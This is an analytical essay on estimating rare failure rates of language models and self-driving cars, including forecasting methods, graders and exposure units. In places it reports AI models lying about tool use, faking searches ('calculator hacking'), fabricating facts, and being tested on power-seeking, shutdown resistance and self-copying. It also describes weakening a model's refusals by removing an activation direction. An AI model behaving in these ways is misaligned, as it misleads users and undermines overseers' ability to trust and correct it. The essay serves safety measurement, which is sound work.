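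Missed cases are harder to deal with than false alarms. A developer that knows its grader catches 48% of cases can correct for the misses by requiring about 6.3 million conversations without a failure instead of 3 million. But measuring that 48% means finding the missed cases, which are in the conversations that nobody reads. To show with 95% confidence that the grader misses no more than one case per million conversations, people would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations and find no failures. At five minutes each, that is 250,000 hours, or 125 people working for a year.

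An easier check is to hide known harmful replies among ordinary ones and see how many the grader catches. This works for familiar harms but reveals little about kinds of harm the developer has not thought of. Graders can also miss familiar harms in particular forms. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 of the 76 missed replies presented harmful material as education or explanation, so a tester who hid only blunt examples would overestimate how many harmful replies the grader catches.

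*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a partial remedy that resembles importance sampling for cars. A machine-learning model helps choose a sample that contains more violations, and language models label the content. If 90 percent of the harmful conversations were among the 0.1 percent that look riskiest, reviewers would find about 90 cases in 100,000 conversations from that group, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of the same size. According to the paper, daily estimates are still very uncertain when violations are very rare, though pooling data over a week reduces the uncertainty. The labels can also change when a provider updates its language model, so the developer has to recheck the labeler each time. As with the fallen loads in simulated traffic, harms outside the group that looks risky are still rarely detected.

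### Crashes leave records

A crash is much easier to count than a language model's failure. It usually leaves damage or an injury, and the other driver, an insurer or the police often has a reason to record it. Kalra and Paddock cite figures suggesting that up to 60 percent of human crashes go unreported, which would make the true count up to 2.5 times the reported one, not thousands of times. Teoh and colleagues could read every company report by hand, and judged about one incident in six to be a reportable crash.

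A harmful reply may leave no trace apart from the text. A user who asked for weapon instructions and received them will not complain, and one who received false medical advice may never find out. The developer has the conversation but must recognize the harm from the text, often without knowing what the user did next. The same wrong dose may harm nobody in a conversation about a novel but might kill a patient who follows it. Some failures of language models do leave clear records, such as a deleted database or an unauthorized payment. For those, language models have an advantage over cars because it is easier to run many trials.

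### Driving as a lesson for AI

*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a widely discussed essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, was written before most of this evidence existed. It argued that self-driving cars had progressed slowly because machine-learning benchmarks measure average performance, while driving requires good performance in the worst cases. The best models reached about 99.9 percent accuracy on a standard test of reading handwritten digits. American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions.

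The statistical part of this argument is sound. The digit test has 10,000 images, so even a perfect score could not rule out an error rate of 3 in 10,000. The comparison with drivers is weaker, because misreading a digit is not comparable to causing a death. Commenters on *Humans are very reliable agents* objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions with another decision, and that engineers have designed roads, cars and jobs around the mistakes people make. If only one decision per mile could be fatal, the rate is 1 in 100 million, which is a hundred times worse. The essay also described self-driving cars as stuck in testing, which Waymo's record since then contradicts.

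The essay's example for language models is a fast-food worker who shouts a racial slur at a customer. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and alyssavance guesses that about one such incident a year reaches the news and that this is 10 percent of the total. That gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. To show that a chatbot's rate is as low, a developer would need about 7.7 billion conversations without a slur, which 900 million weekly users would supply in about two months. But the human rate depends on the guess about reporting, so undetected incidents make it uncertain, as they do the chatbot's rate. If only one incident in 1,000 reaches the news, the human rate is 1 in 25 million, a hundred times higher.

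Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, argues more broadly in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driving software and chatbots rely on the same kind of statistical guessing, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. Her best example is a Cruise car that hit an articulated bus in 2023. The software guessed where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected correct data from its laser sensor.

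This is good evidence that new kinds of failure will appear, but it does not show how often they will happen or whether there will be more failures in total than with people. Cummings also writes that self-driving cars have rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human drivers. Waymo's later figures show about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers would have had. The two figures may cover different companies and severities, but Waymo's shows that this kind of software does not have to have a high rate. RAND's arithmetic does not depend on the shared technology, since Littlewood and Strigini reached similar conclusions about conventional aircraft software.

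Cummings concludes that AI companies should not police themselves. The detection problem is a further reason, which her article does not mention. Police, hospitals and insurers learn of many crashes without the carmaker's help, but in most cases only the AI developer can search its users' conversations, and it also chooses the grader.

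## Forecasting language-model failures too rare to appear in testing

A carmaker cannot repeat the same near miss a thousand times on a public road, and it learns from each one only whether the car crashed. The developer of a language model can send the same request as often as it likes. It sometimes doesn't need to repeat the request, because the model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular reply gives the chance that the model would write exactly that reply, even if it has never done so. The developer can therefore measure how likely a particular failing reply was in a test where nothing went wrong.

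### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures among far more queries than they test. They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the behavior in question, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

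$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each query independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, 100,000 queries have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one, but a tester who tried 1,000 of them would have a 99 percent chance of seeing none.

A few real queries often carry most of the risk. A sample of 1,000 contains about one query from the riskiest thousandth and probably none from the riskiest hundred-thousandth. The forecaster has to infer how risky the missing queries are from the riskiest ones in the sample.

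Extreme-value theory makes this possible. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of only three families of distribution, whatever the individual values look like. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues proceed as follows:

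1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the sample.
2. Convert each one into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line $\ln S = b - a\psi$, where $S$ is the share of queries that score at least $\psi$.
4. Extend the line. The score that 1 query in $n$ reaches is $\psi_n = (b + \ln n)/a$, and converting it back gives $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

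Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the top 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 1 in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one, roughly |
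|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2.2 |

The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls along a similar line as developers add computing power. Picking the worst of more and more queries is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but whether to trust it depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

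### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behavior. For misuse, they chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the answer, or of its key word, because this takes only a single pass through the model. For misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its role, and then asked Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

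In each case they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecast with results from a much larger set. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Error with the line | Error with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
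| Misuse: elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Misuse: share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned actions: elicitation probability of the riskiest system prompt | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that usually produce the action | 11 times | 12,500 times |

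The line is clearly better than the bell curve, which fits the ordinary queries but not the extreme ones. But its average error, a factor of 47, is still large. Jones and colleagues say that 72 percent of their forecasts for the riskiest misuse query came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line's errors are more often on the cautious side, since it underestimated the riskiest query only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

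The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than the samples. Jones and colleagues stopped there because they needed the true answer to compare with each forecast, and producing it for millions or billions of queries would have cost too much.

In the most realistic test, the researchers drew at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and counted how many contained the key word, instead of reading the probability directly from the model. The forecast for the riskiest query was off by a factor of only about 1.5. In cases where no sampled query produced the key word half the time but one in the larger set did, the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time.

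Estimating elicitation probabilities by counting, however, took 100,000 replies in this test, 100 for each of 1,000 queries. A developer who only wanted to know whether the larger set of 10,000 queries would produce a failure could have sent each of them once, using a tenth as many replies. The method saves work only if the developer can estimate elicitation probabilities with little computation.

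### Estimating one query's risk with fewer replies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, which also shortens simulated crash tests, to estimate rare failures from fewer replies. They first sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it wrote only its most likely reply. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

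Grading errors may inflate the second figure. If the automatic judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, then 63 percent of requests that never produce harmful replies would still show at least one "harmful" reply in 10,000. The judge's false-alarm rate is also the lowest elicitation probability that a developer can measure by counting replies.

Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of each model, in which failures are common. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates the two, and partly remove that direction while the model writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. They then draw replies from the unsafe version and reweight them to estimate the original model's failure rate.

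A long reply can have an extreme weight, as a long trip can in simulated traffic. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' probabilities and by using the unsafe model to generate only the opening tokens. The original model generates the remaining tokens, so they don't change the weight.

The method matches plain sampling's estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, while plain sampling would produce one harmful reply in 10,000 on average. But the comparison used only 10,000 plain replies per request, too few to measure such low probabilities reliably, and left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies. It therefore supports estimates down to roughly 1 in 10,000 but provides little evidence for much lower ones, and some of the method's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The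 method also needs access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can use it only on open models.

Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much a request's wording affects the probability of a harmful reply. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Many paraphrases kept the meaning but shifted this probability by several orders of magnitude. In a check that sampled 100 ordinary replies per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 percent of a set of original requests and to 61 percent of their riskiest paraphrases.

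The 309 requests and 25 paraphrases make 7,725 queries. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of them to forecast the worst case among the other 70 percent. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluated queries with an elicitation probability no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues report that the forecasts were accurate, but this is a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The new set was only 2.3 times as large as the old one, and because the split was random, nearly all of the 309 requests had paraphrases in both sets. Angell and colleagues also used the observed distribution directly, without extrapolating a line beyond it. If no evaluated query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries, which repeats the mistake of treating zero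 observed failures as a zero failure rate. Their estimates are more useful than their forecasts, and they suggest using the estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

### Replaying past conversations

Both studies used queries made up by a language model or a benchmark writer. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead proposed starting from users' old conversations and having a new model write the next reply. They tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the team ran the same graders on real conversations after release. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

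The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Behavior | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
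| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, on calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21. Among behaviors that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time. In the 13 cases where OpenAI could compare replay with its older test, which uses conversations that earlier models handled badly, replay was right in 12 and the older test in 7.

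Replay did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviors and no better on average. Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Developers most need to foresee these large changes, but they do not know before release which behaviors will change.

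The team deserves credit for registering its predictions in advance and publishing its corrections. It filed a first set before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and filed a second set six weeks later, before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table were therefore made blind, though not strictly before the release.

Replay finds only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as Feng and colleagues did with dangerous traffic.

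### Do old queries resemble new ones?

All three methods assume that the test queries resemble those users will send later. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing the test and "deployment" queries from the same generator, and they say they did not study what happens when the two differ. The paraphrase results make this assumption harder to meet, because a sample that covers the same topics as users' queries but words them differently could still give inaccurate risk estimates.

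Williams and colleagues could test the assumption after release. They had GPT-5.4 write replies in conversations from its own users and compared these with its replies in the previous model's conversations. Any difference must come from the conversations. The largest difference for the 20 behaviors was a factor of about 2.5. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies in replay with the ones it had actually given those same users. Differences here come from faults in the simulation, which accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. The two comparisons measure what He and colleagues call the traffic error and the behavior error, which carmakers find very hard to measure separately.

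A likely cause was that OpenAI ran the replay through different software than it uses to serve users, a problem it says it has since fixed. Tools are harder to replay because a model that edits files or sends messages could do real damage, so the team had a second model invent the tools' responses. When the second model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, the sessions were so realistic that a grader picked out the real one only about half the time, no better than guessing.

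The gap between GPT-5.4 and the previous model was only a few months. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a much longer gap in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through five recent OpenAI models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in current use. Ninety-five percent of the predictions were off by less than a factor of about 11. The replayed conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although no model was known to do this when the conversations took place.

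The prediction was much worse where use had changed most. Its errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, than for the other behaviors. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, so they include little of this kind of work.

So the assumption seems to hold well for ordinary chat over a few months, loosely over two or three years, and poorly when people start using models for something new. None of these tests covers attackers, who change their wording until something works. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is most serious for the misuse their method is meant to forecast.

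### From a thousand times the sample to a million

A developer that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion in deployment needs a forecast at a million times its sample size. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the sample size. On logarithmic axes, the larger forecast extends the line twice as far beyond the data, but they expect the method to carry over because they consider this only slightly more extrapolation.

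An error in the slope compounds with distance, so one that makes the forecast share of dangerous queries six times too high or too low at a thousand times the sample size makes it about 36 times too high or too low at a million times. The true relationship may also be curved. If the scores follow one of the other two extreme-value families, the riskiest ones would level off or climb faster than the Gumbel line, and the three families can look alike over a short range. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to overestimate, and by more at greater distances, which could be a sign of such a curve.

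The most serious problem is a kind of query that the sample does not contain. Suppose that 1 query in 10 million comes from someone who has found wording that gets a harmful reply nine times in ten. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss these queries, and a check on 100,000 has a 99 percent chance of missing them, so the forecast would pass its test. A billion queries would include about 100 of them, which would produce about 90 harmful replies. The line in the example above would give queries that dangerous a frequency of about one in 100 trillion. This is the fallen-load problem from simulated traffic, and a better fit to the sample cannot solve it.

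A successful check at a thousand times the sample size justifies forecasts at similar multiples for similar queries, if they allow for errors of a factor of ten or more. If the extrapolated line crosses the developer's limit within that range, the developer has good reason to delay the release. At a million times the sample size, a forecast of danger is still worth investigating, but a forecast of safety is weak evidence because a single unfamiliar kind of query can make it wrong.

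The developer can extrapolate less far by testing more queries. If it measures a million queries from early use, a billion is again only a thousand times as many. At 500 replies per query and 500 tokens per reply, the test would take 250 billion tokens, or only minutes of OpenAI's traffic. The developer could reduce that total by dropping queries that look safe after a few replies, as Jones and colleagues suggest. Grading 500 million replies accurately would be harder than producing them.

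Jones and colleagues also propose updating the forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and refitting the line as they arrive. This would reveal a new wording that elicits the behavior nine times in ten only after somebody had used it. That may be soon enough for offensive remarks, but for weapon instructions the first success could be the harm that the forecast was supposed to prevent.

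## What to count in place of the mile

Anyone who forecasts a language model's failures has to choose a unit, and researchers have chosen different ones. Jones and colleagues forecast failures among queries, Williams and colleagues counted bad replies, and the hypothetical "one in a million" claim was about conversations. Nearly all studies of cars divide by miles, so they seldom have this problem.

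### Why the mile works for cars, and where it fails

A car that drives twice as far in the same traffic has about twice as many chances to crash, so its crash rate per mile stays roughly constant. State agencies also estimate how far people drive, so human crash rates can be expressed in the same unit.

But a mile takes longer to drive on some roads than on others. Suppose a freeway and a city street both have 2 crashes per million miles, and traffic averages 60 miles per hour on the freeway and 20 on the street. The freeway then has three times as many crashes per hour of driving. A commuter choosing a route should compare crashes per mile, but someone who drives for a living and works fixed hours should compare crashes per hour.

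A taxi passenger cares most about the trip. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to state data that Hubbard reported. If the share were exactly half everywhere, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82 percent to 64 percent. The 64 percent figure is fairer for a passenger who would otherwise have driven, because the taxi's empty miles are part of providing the ride. For someone who would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, 82 percent is closer, since those taxis also drive empty between fares.

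A rate per mile also doesn't show whether the total number of crashes will fall. At Waymo's published rates, injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced. Waymo wrongly puts the threshold for a net increase in crashes at an 80 percent increase in total driving, which understates its own case. But a ride that replaces a train journey, or a trip that wouldn't otherwise have happened, adds some risk of a crash however low the rate is.

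In aviation, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives accidents per million departures, because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, passenger miles or the number of airplanes in service. Most of the danger comes near the ground. On a typical 1.5-hour flight, landing takes about 1 percent of the time but accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents, while cruising takes 57 percent of the time and accounts for 10 percent of them. Fatal accidents are therefore roughly 200 times as frequent per minute of landing as per minute of cruising.

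Suppose two airlines have the same risk per flight, but one flies 1.5-hour routes and the other 12-hour routes. Per hour, the long-haul airline would look eight times safer, though passengers on both take the same risk each time they board. For a different kind of failure, aviation does use a rate per hour. The requirement for flight computers that Littlewood and Strigini discussed is hourly, which makes sense because a computer can fail at any time while it is running.

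### Crashes, crashed cars and injured people

The event has a unit too, and it has to match the exposure. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, which is a crash-level rate of 0.5 per 100 miles. But each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, which is the vehicle-level rate.

Now suppose that a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. The company records one crash in 100 miles, which is twice the crash-level human rate of 0.5, although the driverless car did as well as each human driver.

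The mistake is easy to make because national summaries usually list crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that matched human drivers would look nearly 80 percent worse if a researcher compared its crashed vehicles per mile with the lower figure. Boeing avoids the problem by counting a collision between two airplanes as two accidents, since each airplane made its own departure.

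*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) probably contains this kind of mismatch. It divides 39 incidents from a public database by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and calls the result, 1.67 per million miles, comparable to a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The 2.1 appears to count each crash once, and counting each vehicle involved would give about 3.7. This error makes the automated cars look worse than they are. But the database consists of incidents that reached the news, which makes the cars look better, because police record many crashes that no journalist covers.

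Counting injured people per mile causes a different problem. Suppose every crash involves two cars and injures one person. While a driverless fleet is small, nearly all of its crashes involve an outside car, so each crashed fleet car accounts for one injured person. If the fleet grew to include every car on the road, each injury would involve two fleet cars. Injuries per fleet mile would halve, even though each car crashed just as often. Waymo therefore counts its own crashed vehicles. The federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so they would not allow a count of injured people anyway.

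### Incidents per mile or miles per incident

Some researchers report miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* cites a study that found human ride-hail drivers had one crash per 15,414 miles, and one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. Crashes per mile are easier to work with because, unlike miles per crash, they can be meaningfully added and subtracted. The same figures convert to 65 crashes per million miles, of which 12 carried a meaningful risk of injury and about 53 did not.

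Miles per crash also distorts improvements, as the RAVE checklist showed with its example of two systems that each gain 250,000 miles per crash. The same gain can mean a large or small drop in the crash rate, depending on where the system started. Developers invite the same mistake when they report a model's hours or tasks between failures.

### Candidates for AI systems

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For AI systems, several things could count as that opportunity.

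| Unit | What it captures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Token | How much text the model writes | Longer answers lower the rate without preventing any failures |
| Message | Each chance to give a bad reply | Harm that builds up over many messages |
| Conversation | The outcome of a whole exchange | Length, since 2 messages and 2,000 count the same |
| User | How many people a failure reaches | How often it reaches each of them, and how much they use the system |
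| Task | Whether a piece of work went wrong | How long or difficult the work was |
| Agent action | Each step that could do damage | The difference between reading a file and deleting one |
| Agent hour | How long the system runs | Speed, since a faster agent takes more actions per hour |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages. These are rates of exposure, because they describe the users' condition and not how often the model responded badly.

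The two psychosis figures are consistent if people with these signs send as many messages as other users and about one in seven of their messages shows the signs. Rounding alone would allow a share anywhere from about one in 15 to one in four. At 900 million weekly users, the user figure comes to 630,000 people a week, even though the message figure sounds reassuring.

The same conversion doesn't work for OpenAI's figures on suicide, which are 0.15 percent of users and 0.05 percent of messages, because the two figures count different events. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs.

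A rate per message is also misleading if the risk changes during a conversation. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply for each of the first 50 messages, and a 1 in 1,000 chance for each one after that. A conversation of 10 messages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one harmful reply, and a conversation of 500 messages has a 36 percent chance. If nearly all messages are in short conversations, the average per message will be close to 1 in 100,000, which understates the risk to the heaviest users. OpenAI has also written that signs of danger can be scattered across messages, so a grader that reads one message at a time may miss them.

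In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues ask how often an AI system encourages or fails to discourage suicidal thoughts in conversations where American users seek support about self-harm. Counting all conversations instead would make the rate depend on unrelated traffic. Suppose users seek this support in 1 conversation in 2,000, and the model responds badly in 1 in 500 of those. The rate over all conversations is one in a million. If the number of conversations about homework and recipes then grows until total traffic has doubled, the overall rate falls to one in two million, while someone who asks for help still faces a 1 in 500 chance of a bad response.

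Their case study also shows how hard it is to keep the numerator in a single unit. The public database they searched had 2 matching reports for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it had 12, and they estimated that those reports covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the reports were composites, and one of these drew on an OpenAI statement that gave a number of users, which an analyst has to convert into conversations before adding it to the other counts.

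Developers can also score one unit and report another in the same test. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early model from the AI company Anthropic, which gave a harmful response in 4 of 328 test cases. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 replies but published a count of prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2 percent. If a prompt counted as harmful after one bad reply, the rate per reply could be from 0.24 to 1.2 percent. Users receive replies, so they would want to know the rate per reply, which the published figure does not give.

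Published failure rates per token, per action and per agent hour are much rarer. OpenAI reports its traffic in tokens, but longer answers can easily lower a failure rate per token. Rates per action and per hour will matter more as agents work longer without supervision.

### One agent in several units

Consider an agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful failure at each action, such as deleting a file that it should have kept. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in $k$ actions is

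$$1-(1-p)^k \approx 1-e^{-kp}.$$

Suppose each action uses 500 tokens, the agent takes 400 actions an hour, a task needs 2,000 actions, and a user assigns three tasks a week for 50 weeks a year.

| Unit | Actions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1/500 | 1 in 50 million |
| Action | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Agent hour | 400 | 0.4% |
| Task | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| User, in a week | 6,000 | 5.8% |
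| User, in a year | 300,000 | 95% |

All six rows describe the same agent. A developer could truthfully advertise one failure per 50 million tokens to a customer who will almost certainly have a failure within a year.

Changing the unit can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival agent has 1.5 failures per 100,000 actions but finishes the same task in 1,000 actions. Its failure rate per action is 50 percent higher, but it fails in 1.5 percent of tasks instead of 2.0 percent, so a customer who wants tasks completed should prefer it.

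Converting a failure rate per action into a rate per task assumes that failures are independent. If the agent repeats each mistake 20 times before it stops, the rate per action can still be 1 in 100,000, but only 1 task in 1,000 will contain a failure. A developer can't calculate one rate from the other without knowing how the failures cluster.

### Does an agent's risk grow with the length of the task?

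Task length could replace the mile if a task twice as long carried a predictable amount of extra risk. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. It measures an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human time) at which the agent succeeds on half its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. A success rate per task therefore means little unless the tester also says how long the tasks were.

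Ord proposed a simple way to convert task length into success rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every human-minute of work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed in 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, a smaller gap than the one METR measured.

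Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since abandoned this idea and now thinks the failure rate falls as a task goes on. (This is a different Zhao from the ones who wrote about road testing.) Zhao argues that METR's success curve cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half ten minutes. The average success rate is then 47 percent on one-hour tasks and 44 percent on two-hour tasks. Each kind of task has a constant failure rate, but nearly all the hard tasks fail in the first hour, so an agent that survives that hour appears to be nearly safe.

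Zhao's solution is to run the same tasks repeatedly. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long, even if some tasks are much harder than others. For five leading models in METR's older data, two runs both succeeded more often than a constant failure rate predicts. Under Zhao's assumptions, which cannot be tested with these data, that is evidence against both a constant failure rate and a falling one. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how the researchers obtained the human completion times.

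One possible explanation is that the risk rises as a task goes on. Another is that human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. This fits the second explanation well, because it suggests that the outcome often depends more on the particular task than on chance. But runs launched together may also share setup faults, which would produce some of the same agreement.

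Human minutes are therefore not yet a reliable substitute for miles. Neither are agent hours, since nobody has shown that failures are proportional to them.

### Choosing a unit

The best argument for one standard unit is that it stops companies from picking the unit that makes them look safest. If every driverless-car company published crashes per million miles, a regulator could compare them directly. But the mile works because driving is one activity. A standard failure rate per conversation would count a question about a recipe and an agent's 2,000 actions on a company's servers as the same exposure to failure.

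Mengesha and colleagues prefer to match the unit to the question, and accept that one harm can give rise to several valid questions. Their method compares harm with exposure in two periods. If both exposure and harm per unit of exposure grow, they call the trend "escalating" and recommend an urgent response. If exposure grows while harm per unit falls, they call it "mitigating", which suggests that the safeguards work. The choice of unit can decide between the two:

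| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 150 million |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rate per million users | 10 | 13.3 |
| Rate per million conversations | 1 | 0.67 |

The trend in these invented figures is escalating per user and mitigating per conversation, because each conversation became safer while people had twice as many of them. A public health agency would want the rate per user, and an engineer checking whether a new safeguard works would want the rate per conversation.

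For this reason it is better to report failure rates in several units, as OpenAI did for signs of mental distress. This takes little extra work, because a developer that has counted its failures usually also knows its numbers of messages, conversations and users. A company may advertise whichever rate looks best, but it could reduce this risk by publishing the raw counts, and by naming the main unit for each harm before it sees the results.

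The main unit should be the one that best predicts failures in new uses. Boeing uses departures for a similar reason. Suppose a company finds 50 harmful replies in a million chatbot conversations that average 5 messages each, then uses the same model in a tutoring product where conversations average 20 messages. In a million tutoring conversations, it should expect about 50 harmful replies if risk depends on the number of conversations, or about 200 if it depends on the number of messages. Chance would move these counts by only about 14 and 28 either way, so one comparison could show which unit predicts better.

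A count of 400 would mean that neither unit works. The risk per message might rise in long conversations, or students might ask for more dangerous things than other users do. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have to vary conversation length while keeping the request the same. Zhao recommends the equivalent experiment for agents, observing the same task at several lengths.

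## Safer than whom: drivers, professionals and earlier models

Whether a failure rate is good or bad depends on what it is compared with. Waymo's main benchmark is all human drivers in the places where it operates, including people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo chose it because it shows how the cars change the status quo, which is the basic question about any new vehicle technology. Teoh and colleagues, who used a similar benchmark, caution that beating it does not make a car "safe", because it reflects how people drive on average rather than how well a person could drive.

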